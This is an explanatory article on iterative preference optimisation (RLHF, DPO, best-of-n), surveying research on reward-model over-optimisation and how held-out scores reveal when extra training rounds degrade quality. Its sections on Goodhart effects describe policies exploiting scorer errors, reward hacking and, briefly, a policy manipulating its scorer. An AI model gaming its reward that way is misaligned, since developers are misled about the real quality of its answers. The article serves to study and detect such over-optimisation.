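# How many rounds of iterative preference optimisation are safe, and how held-out metrics reveal over-optimisation

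## What a round of preference optimisation is and where the scorer comes in

Iterative preference optimisation trains a language model in rounds, using comparisons between answers. In each round, the model generates answers to a batch of prompts, a person or a program ranks them, and an update to the model's weights makes the preferred answers more likely. The next round starts from the updated model. Developers use the method late in training, after pretraining on a large body of text and supervised fine-tuning on example answers. It is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) credits with the success of ChatGPT's release. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta ran six rounds on its Llama 3 models.

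A round is one cycle of generating answers, scoring them and updating the model. The policy is the model being trained, the scorer is whatever ranks or grades its answers for training, and the training score is the score it gives those answers. If the training score has risen again after round k, we still have to decide whether to run round k+1.

The training score alone cannot show how many rounds are safe. Every round pushes the policy towards answers that score well, so the score should rise whether the answers are improving or the policy is drifting towards the scorer's mistakes. With enough training, true quality can fall while the training score still climbs, which is over-optimisation. Detecting this requires a held-out score, meaning any measurement of quality that training does not optimise. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) trained a model to put another model's internal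 activations into words, using up to six rounds. Gains were large in the first few rounds and small in the later ones, while repetition within the outputs kept growing. The researchers chose their model by its validation performance instead of taking the one from the last round.

### One prompt, two answers

Suppose the policy generates two answers to the prompt "Can I freeze cooked rice?" Answer A says in two sentences that you can, if you cool it quickly and reheat it until it steams. Answer B spreads the same advice over five paragraphs and gets the storage time wrong. The scorer ranks A above B. The prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer make a preference pair, and the update changes the policy's weights so that A becomes more likely relative to B. A real round does this for thousands of prompts at once. The changes also carry over to prompts outside the batch, which is the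 purpose of the training but also how a scoring mistake spreads.

Most recipes generate more than two answers per prompt and pair the best with the worst. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), for example, generated 16.

The labels can come straight from people, but people are slow and expensive. Developers therefore usually fit a reward model, a language model whose last layer outputs a single number, to a stock of human comparisons. The standard link between numbers and comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives the probability that a labeller prefers answer A to answer B on prompt x as

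$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big)$$

where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If A scores one point more than B, the model predicts that labellers choose A 73% of the time; with a two-point lead, 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its weights to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible, that is, minimising the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

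Only the difference between scores enters the formula. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change the result, so a training score of 3.1 means nothing by itself, and raw scores from two reward models are not comparable. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) deals with this by shifting each reward model's scores so that the starting policy averages zero.

The alternative to a reward model is a language-model judge, a general model prompted to grade or compare answers. It needs no fitting and can give reasons. Its faults, according to *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), include a tendency to favour models similar to the judge.

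### How the update uses the scores

An update needs some brake, or the policy may end up far from any text on which the scorer is reliable. The usual brake relies on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from that of another model:

$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)}$$

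Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y | x) is the same probability for the reference model, which training penalises the policy for moving away from. In a simple example, A and B are the only possible answers, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. After an update, the policy gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2. The divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). It would be zero if the policy had not changed.

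KL divergence is not symmetric. Swapping the two models in the example gives 0.223 instead of 0.193, so, as Lambert points out, "KL distance" is only a loose name. The divergence also rises sharply when the policy often gives answers that the reference model rarely gave. If there are only two possible answers, raising the probability of one from 1% to 50% gives a divergence of 1.61 nats. Summing over all possible texts is infeasible for a real model, so developers sample answers from the policy and average the difference in log-probability between the two models. Gao and colleagues plot their results against the distance d, which is the square root of the divergence from the starting model. For the 80/20 policy, d is about 0.44 if the reference model is also the starting model.

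Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref})$$

with λ setting the strength of the penalty. The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (commonly proximal policy optimisation, PPO) makes the high-scoring ones more likely, over and over within one round. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

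The best policy under this objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by e^(r/λ), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If answers A and B each start at 50% and A scores one point higher, A's probability rises to 73% with λ = 1, 88% with λ = 0.5, and more than 99.99% with λ = 0.1. It rises by the same amount if the one-point difference is a scoring error.

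Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches for the same target without a reinforcement-learning stage. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula around: if the best policy follows from the scores, then the scores follow from the policy, as λ ln(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when Bradley-Terry takes the difference between two answers. What remains is a loss that needs only preference pairs and two sets of probabilities:

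$$L_{DPO} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \sigma\left(\lambda \ln \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_c \mid x)} - \lambda \ln \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_r \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

(They write beta for λ; y_c is the chosen answer and y_r the rejected one.) Training compares how much likelier each answer has become relative to the reference model, and widens the gap in favour of the chosen one. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is ln 2, or 0.693. At 80/20 with λ = 0.1, the loss has fallen only to 0.626, so it still pushes strongly to widen the gap. With a single pair, the loss keeps falling however lopsided the odds become, so in practice the number and size of the training steps determine where the movement ends.

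DPO updates the model without a reward model, but it still needs a scorer to label the preference pairs. In the first version, the labels came from a single set of human comparisons. Iterative DPO needs labels on new answers in every round. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) describes the usual solution, which is to fit a separate preference model to existing pairs and then use it to label each new batch.

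Best-of-n sampling uses a scorer without changing the policy's weights. The policy generates n answers, and the one with the highest score is kept, either to show to users or to use as training data. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta sampled several answers to each prompt, scored them with the best reward model then available, and fine-tuned on the winners. The standard formula for the divergence of best-of-n from the plain policy is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.20 nats for n = 8 and about 10 nats for n = 60,000, the largest value that Gao and colleagues tried. Dong and colleagues note that this is an upper bound. For example, if the policy produces only answers A and B, with equal probability, and A scores higher, best-of-two raises the probability of A to 75%. The divergence is then 0.13 nats, compared with 0.19 from the formula, because the two samples are sometimes the same answer.

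### Three arrangements for the scorer

Whether round k+1 is a good idea depends heavily on what happens to the scorer after round k.

A fixed scorer does not change between rounds. Dong and colleagues fitted one reward model to public preference data and used it for three rounds on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy. A large part of this approach's appeal is that it needs no more human labels after the initial fit. The drawback is that the reward model's training data contain none of the answers the policy generates in later rounds.

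When the scorer is retrained between rounds, it gets new labels on answers from the current policy. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes the full loop. The policy from the previous round generates two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a large reward model marks the better one in place of human labellers. A new, much smaller reward model is trained on these labels, and PPO then optimises the policy against it. The large model's score is the gold score, which the experiment uses as the ground truth. Meta followed the same pattern with human annotators for Llama 3. It collected new annotations every round, trained the reward model on everything collected so far, and used only the latest batches for DPO.

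Finally, the policy can score its own answers. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) prompted a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to award its own answers up to five points for qualities such as relevance and clarity, then trained it with DPO on the best and worst of four answers. They argue that a frozen reward model becomes a bottleneck, whereas a model that gets better at answering may also get better at judging. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) also relies only on the model's own judgments. The scorer changes every round, but unlike a retrained scorer, it gets no new human labels after the initial data, so nothing outside the model corrects errors that its answering and judging share.

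### Bias and noise

Goodhart's law describes the danger in all three arrangements: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Lambert distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy scores better on new prompts too, but the score is the wrong measure, so testing on new prompts with the same scorer will not expose the problem.

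How quickly problems appear depends on the kind of error. A biased scorer favours the same feature every time, and length is a familiar example. A reward model biased towards length could rank the five-paragraph answer about rice above the correct short one, and make the same mistake on every other prompt. Dong and colleagues found that the correlation between score and length, across answers to the same prompt, averaged 0.19 for UltraRM-13B, a public reward model, and 0.06 for their own. Both correlations are small, but every update pushes the model towards longer answers.

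Scorer noise is error that varies at random from label to label. Yuan and colleagues' model gave different grades to the same answer when asked repeatedly, so they averaged three grades. If the random errors are independent, averaging three grades cuts the variance of the error to a third. Averaging doesn't reduce bias, because all three grades share it.

Random noise also makes the score misleading, because picking the top-scoring answer partly selects for luck. Gao and colleagues work out the simplest case, where the score equals true quality plus independent noise and both follow a normal distribution. If the two have equal variance, an answer that scores two points above average is on average only one point better. In this model, average true quality still rises with the score, so something else has to go wrong before it falls. Their example is again length. Longer answers may be better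 throughout the reward model's training data but stop being better at lengths beyond any in that data.

Noise can also turn into bias. A reward model fitted to a small batch of noisy labels learns the random errors in that batch, which then bias its later scores.

### What one round contains

Asking how many rounds are safe is therefore of little use without also asking how large each round is. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) sets out an algorithm that takes the number of rounds and the sample size of each round as separate inputs, and published set-ups vary widely in sample size per round. One of them, *TPMM-DPO* (2026), flips some labels at random to test training under noise.

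| Work | Scorer | Rounds | One round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | fixed reward model | 3 | 20,000 prompts, 16 answers each |
| *TPMM-DPO* | fixed reward model, some labels flipped | 3 | 12,000 training examples, one pass |
| Wolf and colleagues | reward model retrained each round | 4 | 1,000 labelled instructions, then 6,000 PPO steps |
| Yuan and colleagues | the policy itself | 2 | 3,964 preference pairs, then 6,942 |

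Papers count rounds differently. Yuan and colleagues report three iterations, but the first is supervised fine-tuning, so only two are rounds of preference optimisation. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* uses "epoch" for a full round, while in *TPMM-DPO* an epoch is one pass over the data within a round. What happens in a round also depends on the algorithm. In a DPO round the scorer labels one batch before the update begins, whereas in a PPO round it scores new answers throughout, so 6,000 steps of PPO give the policy far more opportunity to find the scorer's weak points than a DPO round does.

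Each round can start from the supervised model or from the last policy, and Wolf and colleagues compared the two. Continuing from the last policy lets divergence from the supervised model accumulate across rounds, while restarting resets it each time. The reference model can likewise stay fixed or change between rounds. Dong and colleagues kept the starting model as the reference throughout, but *SAEExplainer* (2026), which trains a model to explain another model's internal features, resets the reference to the previous round's policy before its second round. After a reset, the penalty covers only the change since the previous round, so the policy can move steadily away from the starting model while the reported KL stays modest in every round.

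The distance d is a better unit than the round, but only within a single method. Gao and colleagues found clean trends in KL for each method, but reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for a comparable amount of optimisation, and they advise against using KL to compare different algorithms. A published finding that three rounds did no harm is therefore of little use to another team unless it comes with the algorithm, the number of pairs or steps, the value of λ, how the reference model was treated, and preferably the final distance from the starting model.

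## How much optimisation a single scorer can bear

Measuring how far a policy can be optimised against one scorer before its answers get worse requires a trustworthy measure of quality at many points along the way. Human labels are too expensive for this, because the differences are small and fitting a curve takes many measurements, so Gao and colleagues used a second reward model instead. They worked in 2022 with GPT-3 models, which are weak by current standards, but later researchers have kept returning to their set-up and their two curves.

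### An experiment with a known truth

The gold score came from the 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had built for InstructGPT, its instruction-following version of GPT-3. Gao and colleagues collected 100,000 comparisons by having a policy write two answers to each prompt and using the gold model to mark the better one. They kept back 10% for testing and trained scorers of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each scorer, using either best-of-n or PPO without a KL penalty, and tracked the gold score. They set the starting policy's average gold score to zero and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of one, so a gold score of 0.5 means an average improvement of half a standard deviation.

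On average, the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell as optimisation went on, while the training score kept rising. Individual prompts follow this pattern less closely. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest training score out of 10 was "A sponge", with a training score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100 answers, the top one was a confused answer about a tornado, with a training score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, the top answer was a pothole, and its gold score of 0.55 was higher than the sponge's.

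The experiment measures what goes wrong when a policy is optimised against a small model's imitation of the larger gold model. It leaves out any gap between the gold model and what people want, and Gao and colleagues name this omission as the experiment's main limitation.

### The two curves and where they peak

For best-of-n, the gold score R followed this curve, where d is the distance from the starting model:

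$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

For reinforcement learning it followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The coefficient α sets how steeply the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the scorer's errors reduce it. Both come from fitting the curve to measured gold scores, separately for each method.

Gao and colleagues arrived at the formulas by trying alternatives, so the best evidence for them is a prediction made in advance. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well. The reinforcement-learning formula had no equally clean test, and it can't hold very close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite.

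The two coefficients of each curve determine where it peaks. The slope of the best-of-n curve is α − 2βd, so the curve peaks at d = α/(2β). It returns to zero at d = α/β, twice the peak distance. For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β ln d − β, so the curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold score is βd. It returns to zero when ln d = α/β, at e (about 2.72) times the peak distance. Since KL divergence is d squared, the gold score is back to zero at 4 times the peak KL for best-of-n and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

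The share of the peak gain that survives at other distances doesn't depend on α or β:

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| KL divergence at the peak | α²/(4β²) | e^(2α/β − 2) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/(4β) | β e^(α/β − 1) |
| Share of the peak gain at half the peak distance | 75% | 85% |
| Share at 1.5 times the peak distance | 75% | 89% |
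| Share at twice the peak distance | 0% | 61% |

(One caption in the paper calls α/(2β) the maximum gold score. By the formula it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, with a gain of 1.25 standard deviations. Reaching that peak takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. Losing the whole gain, at 25 nats, would take about 200 billion, too many to draw by accident. If a much weaker scorer peaked at 1.5 nats, 11 samples would reach the peak and about 1,100 would wipe out the gain.

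These sample counts use the standard conversion from n to KL, which gives an upper bound on the KL. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that the bound is accurate when the policy is unlikely to produce the same answer twice among the n samples, which is usually a reasonable assumption for long answers.

Reinforcement learning can over-optimise much more easily. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gain peaks at d = 4.5, or 20 nats, and is gone by 148 nats, which a run can reach just by continuing longer. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If such a run peaks at step 2,000, it has lost about 39% of its peak gain by step 4,000 and all of it by about step 5,400.

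Stopping somewhat early is therefore less harmful than stopping late. With reinforcement learning, stopping at half the peak distance loses 15% of the gain, while continuing to twice the peak distance loses 39%. The peak is hard to locate in advance because its distance depends exponentially on α/β. If β is one third instead of 0.4, the peak moves from 20 nats to 55. A fit to the early part of a run can easily be wrong by that much, so a team has to keep measuring a held-out score until it flattens.

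### What moves the peak

The policy can be optimised further against a larger scorer. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the scorer's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every scorer and β fell as the scorer grew, so the peak was higher and came after more optimisation.

Scorer size still matters with recent models. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models with successive stages of reinforcement learning, compares reward models of different sizes. With a 7-billion-parameter scorer, the training score tended to rise because answers got longer. With a 72-billion-parameter scorer, answer lengths were much more stable, scores on the chat benchmark ArenaHard were higher, and accuracy on a mathematics test rose by about 3%. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, did not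 reliably predict which scorer would work best in training. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, found only modest gains from larger reward models, so relying on size alone would be unwise.

The amount of training data for the scorer also matters, and there seems to be a minimum. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, scorers trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Random guessing gives a loss of ln 2, or 0.693, and scorers trained on 2,000 comparisons averaged 0.686 on test pairs. Four passes over the same 2,000 lowered the loss only to 0.684, while a single pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Above the threshold of about 2,000, every scorer improved with more data, and larger ones generally improved faster. Larger scorers did not cross the threshold with much less data, although this contradicted other results inside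 OpenAI and may be peculiar to the set-up.

Gao and colleagues also suspected that two scorers with the same test loss would withstand optimisation equally well, whether they reached that loss with more parameters or more data. They found weak evidence for this.

Policy size had little effect on over-optimisation in Gao and colleagues' experiments. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because its answers were better to begin with, but both peaked at almost the same KL and had nearly the same gap between training score and gold score. Hou and colleagues also found that larger policies benefit less from a fixed reward model. However, Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes, which is weak evidence for a general rule.

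Surprisingly, a KL penalty raised the training score at a given KL distance from the starting model, but not the gold score. The penalty made the policy settle closer to the starting model, so its effect on quality was the same as stopping early. If this holds more widely, choosing the penalty weight λ and choosing when to stop are the same decision, and a team needs a held-out score to make it. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to other training settings.

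Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment with open models. They used a 7-billion-parameter gold model and flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement among human labellers. With a single scorer and these noisy labels, PPO needed a penalty of λ = 0.2 to avoid over-optimisation, and a penalty that strong sacrificed a good deal of the improvement.

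Training five copies of the scorer from different random seeds worked better. With the lowest of the five scores, or after subtracting an amount that grew with their disagreement, λ = 0.01 was enough and caused no noticeable loss in performance. Averaging the five scores was less reliable. Best-of-n against the average still over-optimised when the labels were noisy, because one badly mistaken scorer can pull the average up.

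### Why the gold score turns down

Goodhart's law covers several mechanisms, which Gao and colleagues connect to the two coefficients using a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant.

Regressional Goodhart is the selection for luck that comes with scorer noise. If the training score S is the true quality Q plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed, the expected quality of an answer with score s is

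$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid S = s] = \mathbb{E}[Q] + \big(s - \mathbb{E}[Q] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{\mathrm{Var}(Q) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the noise has a third of the variance of quality, the ratio on the right is 0.75, and four extra points of score bring three points of quality. They bring only one when the noise has three times the variance of quality. The ratio is never negative, so noise of this kind can't make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues see its effect in α. The training score rises roughly in proportion to d, and α is lower than that slope by the amount lost to noise.

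They attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart, which happens when the policy's answers fall outside the range of the scorer's training data, for example by becoming longer than any answer in it.

The distinction affects what to do about a disappointing gold score. If the gold score is still rising, but more slowly than the training score, noise alone could explain the shortfall, and more labels of the same kind should help. If it is falling, the scorer is probably wrong about the answers the policy now gives, and labels on the old answers won't correct that.

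The classification also includes causal and adversarial Goodhart. In causal Goodhart, the scorer rewards a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative. In the gold-score curves, this would look like regressional Goodhart. In adversarial Goodhart, the policy manipulates the scorer. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and advised caution in extrapolating the curves to more capable models. That caution is more important now that policies are far more capable than GPT-3.

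### Scorers that produce other curves

Optimising against an imperfect scorer does not always make quality rise and then fall. A scorer that adds the same constant to every answer's true quality still ranks the answers correctly, so best-of-n does no harm at any n. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, lists the possibilities from earlier theoretical work on best-of-n: steady improvement, improvement followed by decline, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement.

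Which of these occurs depends on how true quality varies with the scorer's ranking. Rank the policy's answers by training score, let u be an answer's percentile on a scale from 0 to 1, and let q(u) be the average true quality at that percentile. Best-of-n picks an answer from percentile u with density n u^(n−1), so the average quality of its picks is

$$\int_0^1 q(u)\, n\, u^{n-1}\, du$$

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses this to define a hacking threshold, the n at which the derivative is zero and true quality peaks. For example, if q(u) = u − 0.5u²⁰, quality rises with the score up to about the 89th percentile, then falls so steeply that the top-scoring answer is no better than the median one. A single random answer averages 0.48, best-of-8 0.75 and best-of-100 only 0.57. As n grows further, the average approaches 0.5, which is still slightly above that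 of a single random answer. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an unlimited loss, so it can only hold over a limited range of n.

A team can use the same integral to find the best n without running best-of-n at every size. They label a sample of answers from across the percentiles, estimate q(u), and calculate the best n from it. The sample needs many labels near the top, because large values of n get nearly all their answers there.

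Tuning n is worth the effort. According to *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026), best-of-n with a well-chosen n is statistically optimal when the aim is a high win rate, but it is open to reward hacking when n is too large. The paper proposes drawing at random from all the answers whose score clears a threshold instead, so that a larger n no longer hurts.

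A more serious problem for KL limits is that a policy can exploit rare but enormous scoring errors while barely diverging from the reference model. Suppose the chance that a reference-model answer scores above t is 1/t², so that one answer in a million scores above 1,000. A policy that gives such answers one time in a thousand raises its average training score by at least one point, with a KL divergence of only about 0.006 nats. The other 99.9% of its answers are no better or worse than before. If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of one, a one-point increase would take at least 0.5 nats.

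Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high training score and a KL divergence near zero but no more true quality than the starting model. Heavy-tailed errors are those whose extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of quality, relaxing the KL penalty leads to arbitrarily high quality.

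Kwa and colleagues then tested two open reward models, the larger with 7 billion parameters. Scores for model-written text were roughly normally distributed, which suggests light tails. They also searched for strings that the larger model scored too highly. The best one was so improbable that a policy using it 1% of the time would move 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 points. Heavy tails therefore don't seem to be the usual problem, although two small reward models are too few to establish this for scorers in general. The theory's reassuring result for light tails also requires errors to be independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that real errors are.

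### The same hump in direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same hump in DPO, even though DPO trains no separate reward model. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of λ. The held-out score was how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset. They also tested two related methods, IPO, which aims for a fixed gap between the chosen and the rejected answer, and SLiC, which stops widening the gap once it is large enough.

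With all three methods, win rates rose with KL up to a point and then fell. Runs with a weak penalty typically performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. A single round can therefore be too long, and a team that evaluates only the final model won't see that win rates peaked earlier.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL, but a quadratic curve in d did about as well. The data support a rise and then a fall in win rate as d increases, but they don't show which formula describes this pattern.

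Model size mattered more here than in Gao and colleagues' experiment. The 1-billion-parameter policy moved much further from the starting model and over-optimised almost at once, while the 6.9-billion-parameter policy trained with IPO over-optimised little or not at all. This is probably because DPO uses the policy's own probabilities as an implicit reward model, so a bigger policy is also a bigger scorer.

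Rafailov and colleagues tested whether length explained the hump by adding a length correction to the objective for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The correction changed the trade-off between KL and win rate, but the hump remained and may even have got worse. The usual training statistics did not reveal the problem either. For a given model size, neither the loss nor the implicit reward model's accuracy at ranking pairs had a clear relationship with the win rate.

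They attribute this to preference pairs leaving most of the policy undetermined. Suppose the data contain one pair in which A beats B and another in which B beats A, while a third answer, C, never appears. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, any policy that does the same minimises DPO's loss. Such a policy could give A and B half the time each, or it could give C almost always. In a toy problem with a single preference pair, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data, while the probability of the sequences in the data fell.

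### How the number of comparisons limits the gain

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how the amount of preference data changes their coefficients. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one for the gain that is attainable at best. With M comparisons to train the scorer and a KL budget of K nats, it grows as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

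They treat optimisation as picking one answer from many whose true quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of m random answers is about σ√(2 ln m) above average when m is large. A budget of K nats roughly allows a choice among e^K answers, so the gain can't exceed σ√(2K). The data set a second limit: M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and they contain no information about the rest. If p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt, the full bound is

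$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\big(K,\, \ln(1 + 2pM)\big)}$$

Aouad and colleagues also construct a procedure that comes within a constant factor of this bound, with or without noise in the labels.

K should therefore grow in step with ln(pM). A smaller K means less optimisation than the data could support, and a larger K risks over-optimisation. With ten times as many comparisons, K can rise by about 2.3 nats, which for best-of-n means sampling about ten times as many answers.

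Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to supply the gold scores. They trained scorers with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each scorer, they sampled up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score achieved at any n, the number of answers sampled per prompt. For the smallest scorer, a straight line in √log M, where M is the number of training comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M.

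The evidence that growth follows √log M is weaker than the evidence that it is slow. For the smallest scorer, a line in log M explained 99.0% of the variation, practically the same as √log M. With noisy labels, which disagreed with the noiseless ones in about a third of cases, log M fitted very slightly better than √log M. For the two larger scorers with noiseless labels, √log M fitted better by a small but statistically significant margin.

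Either way, the returns on labelling diminish quickly. If the peak gain were proportional to √log M, going from 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons would raise it by 15%, labelling 90,000 more to reach 100,000 would raise it by another 12%, and going from there to a million would raise it by another 10%. The fitted lines also have an intercept, which the paper doesn't report, so the true percentages may differ, but each tenfold increase still adds less in absolute terms than the one before.

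The larger datasets also covered more prompts. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Some of the improvement may come from the wider range of prompts, in which case a team that collects more labels on the same prompts should expect a smaller improvement.

The law also hasn't been tested on training that updates a policy, as iterative preference optimisation does. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers that imitates reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Both methods only select from answers the starting model wrote, and with 8,192 answers per prompt the divergence can't exceed 9 nats. PPO or DPO can make answers common that the starting model would almost never have given, and the scorer is least reliable on those. The law hasn't been tested with human labels either. For now,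 it is better suited to deciding how many comparisons to collect than to setting a KL budget for PPO.

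## Why repeated rounds against the same scorer amplify its errors

If the scorer stays the same, round 4 pushes the policy in the same direction as rounds 1 to 3. Whether the answers get better or worse depends on the policy's total distance from the starting model, so splitting training into rounds does not allow more optimisation against that scorer before the answers get worse.

### One long optimisation in pieces

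The reinforcement-learning curve of Gao and colleagues can be applied to successive rounds. This example uses the same invented coefficients as before, α = 1 and β = 0.4, and assumes that each round adds 1.5 units to the policy's distance from the starting model.

| Round | Distance d | KL from the starting model (nats) | Gold gain | Change in this round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.26 | +1.26 |
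| 2 | 3.0 | 9.00 | 1.68 | +0.42 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 20.25 | 1.79 | +0.11 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 36.00 | 1.70 | −0.09 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 56.25 | 1.46 | −0.24 |
| 6 | 9.0 | 81.00 | 1.09 | −0.37 |
| 7 | 10.5 | 110.25 | 0.62 | −0.47 |
| 8 | 12.0 | 144.00 | 0.07 | −0.55 |

The gain peaks after round 3 and has almost disappeared by round 8. Round 1 brings 70% of the peak gain, and the first two rounds together bring 94%. Rounds 2, 3 and 4 end within 0.11 standard deviations of each other, so a team would need a precise held-out score to tell them apart. The losses then grow with every round.

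Halving the step to 0.75 moves the peak to round 6, and the gain lasts until about round 16. Doubling it to 3 gives gains of 1.68 after round 1, 1.70 after round 2 and 1.09 after round 3. The "safe" number of rounds against this scorer is therefore six, three or two when each round moves the policy by 0.75, 1.5 or 3.

The example assumes that distances add up across rounds. Gao and colleagues make the same assumption when they extend their curve to several rounds, based on how KL grew during their runs. If each round moved the policy in an unrelated direction, the KL divergences would add up instead, and the peak would come at round 9. Adding distances is more plausible because rounds against the same scorer all push the policy in the same direction. KL then grows with the square of the number of rounds. Six rounds that each move the policy 2.25 nats from the previous one leave it 81 nats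 from the starting model, whereas adding up the KL logged for each round would give 13.5.

### How resetting the reference compounds a bias

Many iterative recipes reset the reference model to the latest policy after each round, and the scorer's preferences then multiply.

The exact optimum of the first round multiplies the starting model's probabilities by e^(r/λ) and rescales them. If the result becomes the new reference, the second round multiplies by the same factor again. After k rounds,

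$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{k\, r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

This is also the optimum of a single round with the penalty divided by k. Ten rounds at λ = 0.1 have the same target as one round at λ = 0.01, a setting few teams would choose deliberately. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (Shu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves the result for tasks where a program checks the answers. This is an advantage in those tasks, because correct answers become more common with every round. But the algebra holds for any fixed score, including a wrong one. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) points to the same accumulation in diffusion models.

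Suppose 10% of the starting model's answers have some feature, such as an unnecessary closing summary, and the scorer's bias towards it doubles its odds in each round. If the answers are otherwise equally good, the share with the feature after k rounds is

$$p_k = \frac{1}{1 + 9 \times 2^{-k}}$$

which gives 18, 31, 47, 64 and 78% after rounds 1 to 5. If the reference stays at the starting model and λ is unchanged, the optimum is 18% after every round, because each round has the same target.

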